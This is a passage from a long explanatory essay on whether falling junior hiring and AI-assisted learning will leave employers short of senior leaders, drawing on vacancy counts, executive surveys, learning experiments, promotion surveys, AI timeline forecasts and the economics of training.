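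Companies' own finance departments, which also employ accountants, seem to be moving the same way. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026* (2026) reported that 64% of chief financial officers expected finance to shift away from junior roles. Only 8% had deployed AI at scale in finance, so graduates could lose openings in these departments well before AI does the work.

### What the counts show

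Counts of vacancies and staff broadly support the more pessimistic surveys. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026), Statistics Canada found that vacancies asking for less than three years' experience fell between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while those asking for more than five years' rose. Job advertisements on Indeed in the United States shifted the same way in 2025. Chief executives who plan to replace junior staff with mid-level staff are therefore describing a shift that was already visible in the job market.

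These vacancy figures do not include employers' reasons. Rola Helou, who heads the Canadian HR body CPHR, warned of a "crisis in a few years" if employers stop hiring entry-level workers now. She also suggested that automated screening might be rejecting graduates who lack the required experience, which would be another way for AI to keep beginners out of jobs, even when it does none of the work.

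The reported hiring freezes are harder to reconcile with the size of the fall in employment. In Iscenko and Curto Millet's cohort example, a complete halt to hiring shrinks the number of workers aged 22 to 25 by a quarter in a year. If 21% of employers stopped hiring beginners, and those employers were of typical size, the number would fall by about 5% a year. In the Stanford payroll data, total employment at those ages fell by about 2% over three and a half years. Many of the freezes must therefore have been recent, partial, short or at small firms, unless other employers hired most of the people affected.

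The counts also don't clearly support Strada's optimistic result. If AI had increased junior hiring at 47% of organisations in 2025 and reduced it at only 13%, junior advertisements would probably have risen that year, but on Indeed they fell by 7%. Cuts at a few large firms could have outweighed growth at many small ones, as in the invented example above. Factors other than AI could also have reduced hiring at the same firms, since Strada asked respondents only about AI's effect.

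NACE's figures come closer to a count, since employers forecast how many graduates they will hire. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) projected 1.6% more hires from the class of 2026, and by April the projection had risen to 5.6%. Neither this increase nor the graduate unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu found for the summer suggests a collapse. But both NACE figures are projections from a small sample. According to NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* (2026), about a fifth of eligible members replied in spring, and a few large recruiters can change the total substantially.

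In Britain, reports on graduate recruitment and job advertisements have given different impressions. In August, The Global Recruiter's *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report* (2026) described a low point in graduate advertisements on the job site Adzuna. In October, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) reported that graduate jobs had stabilised, and Wonkhe's *A slightly better outlook for graduate jobs* (2026) read the ISE results as a market in flux. The ISE and Adzuna findings can both be right because ISE's members tend to be large employers with formal graduate schemes, which may fill hundreds of places from one advertisement, while Adzuna's count also covers smaller firms that advertise each job separately.

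Graduates could easily feel that the market is still getting worse. Brooks reports that ISE's average number of applications per graduate job rose 64%, from 86 in 2023 to 141 in 2026. Applicants who use AI to write applications can send many more, so this doesn't mean that 64% more people were competing for each job.

### Plans from 2025

Oliver Wyman Forum's earlier survey, *The CEO Agenda 2025* (2025), recorded chief executives' expectations, which can be checked against what happened next. Over the next two years, 36% expected to have relatively more junior staff and 17% expected fewer. Only one in five planned to replace workers with technology. The survey ran in March and April 2025, so the two years do not end until spring 2027.

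Job advertisements on Indeed and the Stanford payroll data suggest that the market has so far moved in the opposite direction. Oliver Wyman has not published the surveyed companies' hiring records, so some of the 36% may have done what they said. But as a forecast of the market, their answers were wrong within a year.

By early 2026 the chief executives' answers had almost reversed. Fortune (2026) reported that only 17% planned to make junior roles a bigger part of their workforce, while more than 40% planned to cut them. John Romeo, who leads Oliver Wyman's research arm, said junior workers were finding it harder to get hired.

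Some of the reversal comes from a change in who answered the survey. The 2025 survey covered 165 companies listed in New York, at least 140 of them North American. In 2026 only 56% of respondents were North American, and the rest were more inclined to reduce junior roles, with 50% planning to do so in Europe and 69% in Asia-Pacific. These figures imply that about 35% of North American respondents planned reductions. If the regional mix had been the same as in 2025, the overall share for 2026 would have been roughly 37% instead of 43%, still about double the 2025 figure. Kreacic and colleagues also checked the trend against a matched sample of New York-listed companies and found that it held.

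The chief executives may change their plans again. Two-thirds were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and 53% thought it was too early to judge the return on their investment. Among the 12% with the largest financial gains from AI, half planned to shift away from junior staff, but 24% (only about a dozen companies) planned to shift towards them, compared with 17% of those still struggling to see returns. If more firms make the same choice as that 24% once their AI projects are running, the 2027 survey could show a shift back towards junior staff.

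## Can judgement be learned without routine work?

Even if employers resume hiring juniors, those recruits will spend their first years working with AI. People who fear a shortage of future leaders assume that routine tasks teach judgement and that juniors learn less of it when they work with AI. Either assumption could be wrong. Juniors may learn little from writing their hundredth standard report, or they may learn as much by questioning an AI's draft as by writing their own.

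Research on learning gives the first assumption some support. The psychologist Manu Kapur found that people understand a method better when they try and fail to solve an unfamiliar problem before being taught it than when they are taught it first. Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down but help them remember. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses a similar idea, "productive struggle", to argue that damage to early careers could also weaken judgement at senior levels.

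These ideas are about struggling with problems, but much routine work stops being a struggle within weeks. They therefore support letting juniors attempt difficult things more than they support preserving routine tasks. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) goes further and credits routine work with training today's experts.

### Software engineers in South Korea

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 South Koreans in March 2026, for about 50 minutes each, about what had changed in their field. Eight were students or recent graduates in computer science or electrical engineering who had not yet started work. The other six had at least six years' experience in software, at companies ranging from start-ups to large enterprises. Yu and Moon grouped the responses into themes and looked for accounts that contradicted those themes.

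The interviewees described losses at two stages of an engineer's development, the first being university. All eight juniors said they could now get good results there without the effort that coursework used to take. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where AI couldn't do the assignments. He tried to work alone at first but gave up when everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly full marks.

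At the next stage, the first job, newcomers used to fix small bugs, do the initial debugging and write documentation. Most of the seniors said they now did this work themselves with AI. A start-up founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He had started his own career with this kind of work, but he could think of nothing a junior did better than Claude, on a subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70) a month.

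A senior at a large enterprise disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work at big companies, but they have only one such account.

Several of the seniors traced their judgement to years of small tasks and mistakes, which is some evidence that routine work teaches it. But the engineer at the large enterprise recalled that he did dull work without complaining and studied tutorials in his own time, and that colleagues came to trust him with harder tasks. The dull work seems to have helped him more by winning that trust than by teaching him judgement, and an employer could find other ways to decide who gets the harder tasks. Yu and Moon also did not interview people who did the same chores for years and never became senior.

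This kind of study can suggest how AI might interrupt a career, but not how often it does. Yu and Moon recruited through their own contacts and did not test anyone's skills. Because the juniors had not started work, none could describe learning a full-time job alongside AI. South Korea is also unusual in that it has adopted AI very quickly and its strong protection for existing employees shifts the harm from any change onto newcomers.

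### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment that tests more directly whether using AI keeps people from learning. The participants were 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

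The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group was not significantly faster.

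The groups differed most on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise mistakes. People supervising AI need the same skill to check the code it produces.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
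|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

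The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom half averaged about 69%, which is roughly what the programmers without AI scored. So AI did not prevent learning among people who used it to understand the code. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The 86% comes from only two people.

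The set-up also encouraged delegation, because Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat $150. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were experienced programmers learning Trio. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

### Why some people learn more with AI

The design of an AI tool can make a large difference to learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Some students practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor built on it that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

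Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the students who had never had AI. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could similarly overestimate how much they have learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

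*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. All the students then took a test without AI. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

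Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and their unaided essays were also better. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9% of users mainly had it write for them, and they handed in better essays that day but had no such advantage a week later.

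The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them more for doing well. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had good reason to finish quickly. A junior employee with a deadline is usually in a situation closer to the programmers', even if the employer wants its staff to learn.

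An experiment with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked for help.

Law students have also done better after using AI. Four University of Minnesota professors ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. Midwest Frontier AI describes it as comparing the use of AI "from the outset" with its use only as a final editor. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the professors, reports that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. The result surprised the researchers. These students already had at least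 a year of legal training, so the trial does not show how using AI would affect beginners.

### Does the skill last at work?

The best-known evidence that AI can teach beginners comes from the customer-support study mentioned earlier, in which novices gained the most. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that suggested replies to agents as they chatted with customers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

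The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the most productive agents, so it could pass on methods that nobody had written down. This challenges Ide's model, in which a novice can acquire tacit skill only by working alongside an expert. The agents also seem to have learned something lasting, because when the assistant failed, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

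A support agent deals with many similar problems a day and usually finds out within minutes whether an answer worked. A manager who decides whether to close an office may wait years for the result, and may never face the same decision again. Software can learn good replies from thousands of chats, but it has far fewer records of good management decisions to learn from.

Later studies disagree about how much skill remains without the tool:

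- In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, less-educated adults kept some of their gains once the AI was gone, and earlier AI use harmed nobody's average performance. The follow-up came immediately, so the paper does not treat this as durable skill.
- Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone.
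- They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, because the consultants lost their new data-science abilities when they lost the tool.

### Three months with patent lawyers

The closest test of professional judgement is a 2026 trial by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers. It followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The researchers gave a random two-thirds of them an AI patent-drafting tool that they could use in their daily work. After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted a patent from mock inventor notes, and independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

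In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that drafts by lawyers using AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. Everyone then reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. This task is a fair test of judgement because the reviewer has to notice what is wrong or missing in a document that may read well.

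Lawyers who had spent three months with the tool did about 0.32 standard deviations better on this unaided review, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. The gain was mostly among those with at least seven years' experience, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko, reports more strong scores and more weak ones among these juniors.

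Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI had evened out performance but not skill, because only people who already had the foundations could build on them. If he is right, juniors need some practice before AI can teach them much, and the order in which they learn matters more than whether they use AI.

The evidence about juniors is thin, however. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), notes that only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and seven of them had worked without AI. The margin of error for a comparison of 17 people with seven is roughly:

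1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost a similar amount, without the trial detecting it. The researchers may have reduced this uncertainty somewhat by adjusting for differences between the lawyers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. The trial shows that experienced lawyers improved, but not that juniors learned less.

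The trial was also smaller than planned. Autor (2025) registered a maximum of 350 participants for *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, but only 133 took part, and 91 of them completed every stage. Google paid for the study, supplied the tool and employs all of Autor's co-authors. The result for juniors does little to promote the tool, so Google's interest is not an obvious reason to doubt that result.

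Some research covers a longer period, but it comes from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they also did worse in entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have done worse anyway.

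### What HR leaders said in December 2026

Managers who supervise juniors have begun to describe similar problems. On 6 December 2026, *Human Resources Director* published remarks from a roundtable of senior HR leaders. The leaders described what they had noticed, but no one at the roundtable presented test results or compared recent recruits with earlier ones.

Sarah Novelli of the facilities company BGIS recalled looking up employment law and contracts when she didn't know an answer. She can now tell when ChatGPT gets such a question wrong, but said that new starters don't yet have the experience to do this. At their age, Novelli might not have spotted the mistake either. The important questions are whether she gained this ability by looking things up, and whether today's juniors will gain it some other way.

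Nicola Lumaris of the logistics group Aramex said that many tasks she learned on as a graduate, including payroll, are now outsourced, offshored or automated, so AI is only one reason juniors no longer do them. Ben Whitfield of the professional services firm Marsh wanted juniors back in the office, where they can learn by listening to colleagues. The New York Fed's research on feedback supports him, and bringing them back would make sense whether or not AI was the problem.

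Alex Stathatos of the energy management firm Landis+Gyr complained about emails in which people build arguments from whatever Microsoft's Copilot gives them. She did not say the senders were junior. The same article cites a University of Melbourne survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which two-thirds of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Careless use of AI is evidently common among experienced staff too.

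### Practice that doesn't depend on routine work

Employers may be able to teach judgement without keeping the routine work. One of the engineers Yu and Moon interviewed described how her team trains newcomers. They first correct something as small as a missing full stop, and take the change through review and release into the real product. The tasks then get larger, and nobody explains how to solve them. Finally, the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and fix it. A redesigned junior job could include this kind of training, which needs very little routine work but a fair amount of colleagues' time.

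Yu and Moon also point to aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots go on flying manually, and American nuclear operators must train regularly in simulators for emergencies they rarely see. These examples show that an industry can keep people practising skills that automation has made unnecessary day to day. But this practice mostly maintains skills that people already have, whereas juniors still have to acquire them.

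Simulators could help with that as well. Gartner's *CHROs Must Accelerate Learning and Development* (2026) recommends practice environments that run on AI, along with peer learning and regular access to experienced colleagues. It also predicts that by 2030 overreliance on AI will worsen decisions at 30% of organisations. The Signal reports that KPMG, Deloitte and a group of six firms have developed simulated practice for their staff, but that every result published up to September 2026 measured how satisfied people were rather than whether they got better at the work.

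### The study that is missing

These studies measure how well people answer questions about code, solve school mathematics, write essays, deal with customers or correct patents, and none measures leadership. Leaders need some of the same judgement, but they also have to set priorities, earn their staff's trust and take responsibility for decisions made with incomplete information.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review published in October, notes that most of the experimental evidence comes from short tasks, education or single occupations, and calls for field studies that follow people over time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains this gap. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of workers but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

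A study of future leaders would have to follow new recruits at several large employers for at least ten years. The employers would randomly assign some teams to use AI from the first day and others to attempt each new kind of task alone before using AI. Pay, supervision and the number of recruits would have to be the same in both groups, or the study could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of better mentoring or a smaller intake.

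Every year the recruits would review work containing hidden mistakes, once with AI and once without, and assessors would score them without knowing which group they were in. Testing both ways matters because future leaders will normally have AI, and a loss of unaided skill does less harm if they can still tell when the software is wrong. Later, researchers would compare how well the teams led by the recruits perform, how many of their staff leave and how well their decisions turn out. Promotion alone would be a poor measure, since a firm short of good candidates may promote weaker ones.

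Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that 10% of recruits would normally become fit for a senior post, and that early use of AI reduces this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group at the end is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

If only 35% of recruits stay with their employer for ten years, as in the invented firm earlier, and researchers lose touch with the rest, the researchers would have to start with nearly 3,900 recruits in each group. They could start with far fewer if they also followed the people who leave, some of whom will become leaders elsewhere. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would increase the number of recruits needed, because members of a team tend to learn from the same people.

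The yearly tests could show a difference in judgement much sooner, perhaps within two or three years. About 175 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, though the study would need more if people in the same team tend to score alike. Researchers would still have to wait to find out whether people who do well on the tests become good leaders. Employers will have replaced their AI tools several times by then, so the study would need to enrol a new intake every year to show whether the results still hold with newer systems.

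## Will employers run short of senior people?

If too few of their own juniors become ready for senior posts, employers can recruit from outside, promote people sooner or give more of the work to AI. Any of these could prevent a shortage, even if junior hiring stays low and recruits learn less than they used to.

### Hiring from outside

A company that needs a head of finance can recruit someone who already does the job at a competitor instead of training one, and this may cost less than ten years of graduate schemes. Some people are ready for senior work long before their own employer has a vacancy, so moving suits them too.

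But outside recruits are often worse value than they look. Matthew Bidwell's *Paying More to Get Less* (2011) compared people whom an American investment bank hired from outside with people it promoted into similar jobs. The outsiders had more experience and education on paper, and the bank paid them about 18% more. Yet they got lower performance ratings for their first two years and were more likely to leave. They probably had to learn how the bank worked and whom to ask, which the insiders already knew. Still, many firms would pay 18% more for a few senior people to avoid the cost of training dozens of juniors.

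The larger problem arises when every firm does this. Suppose ten firms each need five new senior people a year, but only 40 people in the industry become ready each year. Ten posts will stay empty, whichever firms hire the 40. Recruiting from outside increases the total only if it brings in people who were not already in the pool, such as retired managers, parents returning to work or experienced people from abroad.

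The bidding would raise senior pay, which would give firms a reason to train juniors again. But new recruits wouldn't be ready for years, and by then firms may have trained too many. Ide cites a 2026 model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes the number of juniors a firm wants for each senior, causing a hiring freeze and then a period in which hiring rises and falls. If today's freezes are partly of this kind, some junior hiring will return without anyone having to persuade employers.

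### Promoting people earlier

Firms could also promote people earlier. In *AI is accelerating the next generation of leaders*, Christian Schmitz (2026), chief executive of International Workplace Group (IWG), argues that AI gives capable young people knowledge that used to take years of repetition and access to the right colleagues. Schmitz's view is that people now reach the same standard for leadership sooner, so employers should promote on ability and ignore time served.

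Even a modest speed-up would make a large difference. In the invented firm that cut its graduate intake from 100 to 70, an intake of 100 shrank by 10% a year to 34.9 people after ten years. An intake of 70 is down to the same number much sooner:

70 × 0.9^6.6 = 34.9

Promoting people a little over three years earlier would therefore make up for the whole cut, provided 10% were still fit for a senior post. If only 7% were fit by then, each intake would yield 2.4 senior people, no more than if the firm waited the full ten years.

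Schmitz's evidence is IWG's own survey, the "Z-Suite" report, which the HR press covered in October 2026. The Spanish trade site MarketingNews had already reported the results on 15 September in *La IA impulsa a los jóvenes profesionales hacia los puestos de dirección* (2026). Neither Schmitz nor MarketingNews gives the number of people surveyed, the countries they work in or how IWG chose them.

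| Who answered | What they told IWG | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Younger employees are reaching leadership posts earlier than previous generations did | 80% |
| Senior leaders | AI is speeding up the rise of younger leaders | 82% |
| Senior leaders | They would be willing to appoint someone from Generation Z to a senior post | 92% |
| Leaders aged 21 to 29 | AI gives them knowledge that once took years of experience | 80% |
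| Leaders aged 21 to 29 | AI lets them do tasks above their current level | 79% |
| People aged 21 to 29 | They are likely to hold a senior leadership post by the age of 30 | 95% |

These are opinions about promotion, and IWG published no promotion records with them. The 92% figure is also weaker evidence than some coverage suggests. Human Resources Director's *AI adoption challenges HR leaders to rebuild the entry-level pipeline* (2026) says senior leaders "would now appoint" a young candidate, whereas Human Resources Online's *AI is fast-tracking the rise of the ‘Z-Suite’* says only that they would consider it. Most executives could imagine one exceptional 28-year-old in a senior job without planning to promote many.

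The 95% can't come true for young people in general. If a firm has 200 people in their twenties and 20 senior posts, at most 10% of the 200 could hold one, and only if nobody older did. Some of the young respondents were already leaders, which may explain their confidence and makes them a poor guide to others their age.

International Workplace Group sells flexible office space, so it gains less directly from this message than a training company would. But its customers include growing young firms, and a story about ambitious young leaders who value flexibility is good publicity.

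Other surveys are less positive about the same generation. *Only 6% of UK managers think Gen Z is work-ready* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by CMI, a British management body, which found that 45% of young people felt ready for work but only 6% of managers thought they were. Of those managers, 82% had moved into management without any training, which is another reason for caution about quick promotion.

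### Readiness or scarcity

If young people really are rising faster, they may be ready sooner, or employers may have nobody else to choose. The fall in junior hiring is too recent to be a plausible cause. It began at AI-adopting firms in early 2023, so the people those firms did not hire would have less than four years' experience today, and few of them would be competing for senior posts.

Senior people could also become scarce for other reasons, such as too few workers wanting to manage. *87 per cent of Gen Z Say No to Being Boss* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Walters in which 87% of Generation Z workers did not want to manage other people, up from 72% in an earlier survey. Deloitte surveyed 22,595 younger workers in 44 countries and summed up their priorities in the title *Stability, skills and well-being more important than quick promotions*.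 When most people don't want to manage, those who do can be promoted quickly without being unusually well prepared.

Someone can want a senior title and a say in strategy without wanting to manage a team, so these results don't necessarily contradict IWG's 95%. The Robert Walters figure is more troubling for employers worried about leadership, because a firm could train its juniors well and still struggle to find managers among them.

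Korn Ferry's *Hitting Your 50s—But Not As a CEO* (2025) describes people in their fifties losing top jobs to both older and younger contenders. Employers can also cover a gap by keeping older executives on, which requires no new training but only postpones the search for a successor.

Anna Crow, who heads HR at the accounting network Plus More, told Human Resources Director that her firms need juniors to work at a more senior level much earlier. She said those juniors have less time to learn the judgement this takes, so early promotion may be harder than it sounds. In the same article, Sam Kidd, who runs the legal software company LawVu, doubted that the old apprenticeship taught as much as people remember. He thought young lawyers learned little from gathering documents and a lot from hearing how colleagues put deals together. If Kidd is right, years served were always a rough measure of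 readiness, and some people could safely move up sooner.

Employers could find out by comparing managers they promoted early with those they promoted at the usual stage. They would need to look at each manager's team results, how many staff left and how many of the managers later stepped down. If early promotion mostly happened where posts had been empty for months, scarcity would be the more likely explanation.

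### AI in senior posts

The worry about future leaders assumes that firms will still need roughly as many of them, but AI will have changed a great deal by the time the graduates firms aren't hiring now would have become senior managers. If that takes ten to fifteen years, someone a firm chose not to hire in 2023 would have reached a senior post between 2033 and 2038, and someone not hired in 2026 would have reached one between 2036 and 2041. The ten-to-fifteen-year range is a common assumption, not a measured figure.

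The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects the change to come long before those dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and give up AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

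If that happens, AI will be able to do most senior work at least five years before the first missing recruits would have been ready for it. The forecast could be badly wrong and still matter here, because AI would reach that level as late as 2033 only if it took more than five times as long as the group expects.

The group's record suggests a smaller error than that. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the expected pace, a development predicted for the end of 2027 would arrive in the second half of 2028.

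But the forecast is not very stable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved. Three months later they made them much earlier, mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. After such a large change in one autumn, the dates could also move back. Other forecasters shortened their timelines that month too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the writer Dwarkesh Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030, but also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

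Anthropic's figures show how quickly AI is taking on work that used to need experience. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. Leading research involves choosing what to do next, which is much closer to a senior job than writing code to someone else's instructions.

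Two earlier measurements are consistent with this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The article also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

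A rough extrapolation shows what that trend would mean for senior work, which often consists of projects lasting months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings, and 7 × 4 months = 28 months

If the pace held, AI could handle a year-long project by about the end of 2028. But the tasks behind this trend are mostly in software and have a clear end. Running a department is ongoing, and much of the work is dealing with people. AI research is also unusually easy senior work to hand over, because an experiment can show fairly soon whether an idea was good.

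### Betting on the forecast

An employer has to decide whether to train people before it knows which forecast is right. In the earlier invented figures, training a junior with AI in the office costs a net $60,000, and the trained person later brings some employer a gain of $80,000. If p is the chance that AI will have made those skills worthless by then, the expected result for employers as a group is:

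(1 − p) × $80,000 − $60,000

This falls to zero when p is 25%, so an executive who accepted even the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range would stop training juniors. A single firm has a reason to stop sooner because it gets only part of the gain.

The forecast could then help cause the shortage it seems to rule out. If most employers stopped training because they expected AI to take over, but AI turned out to need experienced managers, those managers would be scarce and very valuable. If the gain from each one doubled to $160,000, training would have been worthwhile even with a p of 60%. A firm that keeps a moderate junior intake in effect insures itself against the forecast being wrong, and that insurance is worth most when few other firms have it.

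### Responsibility and oversight

AI may be able to do senior work without being allowed to hold a senior post. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires all directors to be human. Clients and regulators also want a named person to answer for an audit or a safety decision. Governments could change these rules, but they usually act more slowly than software companies.

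Someone also has to check AI's output, which grows every year. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes research by the Conference Board, a business research group, which surveyed 775 leaders and interviewed 20. Nearly two-thirds worked in organisations that used AI across several functions or had built it deeply into daily operations. Leaders had to review more AI-generated work while maintaining its quality and developing their staff. In 37% of cases, responsibility for the leadership decisions that AI raised was unclear or inconsistent. Organisations in this position seem to need more experienced people for now, or at least more of their time.

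Expertise also makes AI more useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. This supports the idea that firms will still want people who know a field well, although the data predate the newer models and the division of labour may already have shifted.

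None of this shows that firms will need as many senior people as they have now. The law requires only one human director. If AI does most of the checking, one audit partner might take responsibility for three times as many audits, so a firm could manage with a third of its present partners.

Experience does not guarantee good oversight either. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey by the workplace publication Charter of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of the managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees, and Generation Z was more sceptical. Some of that trust may be justified, since AI often gives the better answer, and the survey did not test whether the AI or the person was right. But even an experienced manager adds little by approving whatever AI produces.

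The case for experienced people is therefore strongest where AI still makes expensive mistakes that an expert would notice. Firms would need fewer of these people than they have managers today, but would have to train each one more deliberately.

### What employers and workers could pay

If employers will still need some of these people, someone has to pay for the training that people used to get by doing routine work. Employers already pay for small parts of it. Plus More, for example, now teaches critical thinking and when not to trust AI's output, alongside its lessons on using Microsoft's Copilot. A course like this costs much less than years of supervised practice.

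An apprenticeship spreads the cost of training over time. The apprentice accepts modest pay for a fixed period, and in the later years the employer gets work worth more than it pays. This works less well when AI can also do the work of those later years.

Employers can also ask recruits to sign an agreement to repay training costs if they leave early. In the invented example, the firm loses $20,000 on each junior, and half of them leave. To break even, it would have to charge each leaver an amount R such that:

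0.5 × R = $20,000, so R = $40,000

Few people in their mid-twenties could pay that. The threat of the debt might keep more of them in the job, which would help the firm, but some would stay with a bad employer because they could not afford to leave. A firm could also overstate what its training was worth. California banned most new agreements of this kind from January 2026, with exceptions including approved apprenticeships. Such a ban protects workers, but it also removes one of the few ways a firm can recover the cost of training someone who leaves.

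The other private solution is lower starting pay. In Ide's model, this could work at less sought-after firms, where experts still pay their novices something, but not at the most sought-after ones, where pay is already zero.

Graduates at elite firms earn good salaries, so employers have more room to cut pay than in the model. A bank could offer its trainees $20,000 less and still fill its places. But more of those places would go to people whose parents could help with the rent, and the bank might lose able candidates who couldn't afford to accept. Loans that graduates repay as a share of later earnings would reduce this problem. Private lenders are unlikely to offer them, but governments can collect repayments through the tax system, as several already do for university fees.

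### Subsidies and levies

Governments have a reason to help pay for training, because other employers also benefit from each person a firm trains. In the invented example, a subsidy of $20,000 per junior would let the training firm break even. A levy on all employers could fund it, so that firms that hire people trained elsewhere would contribute too.

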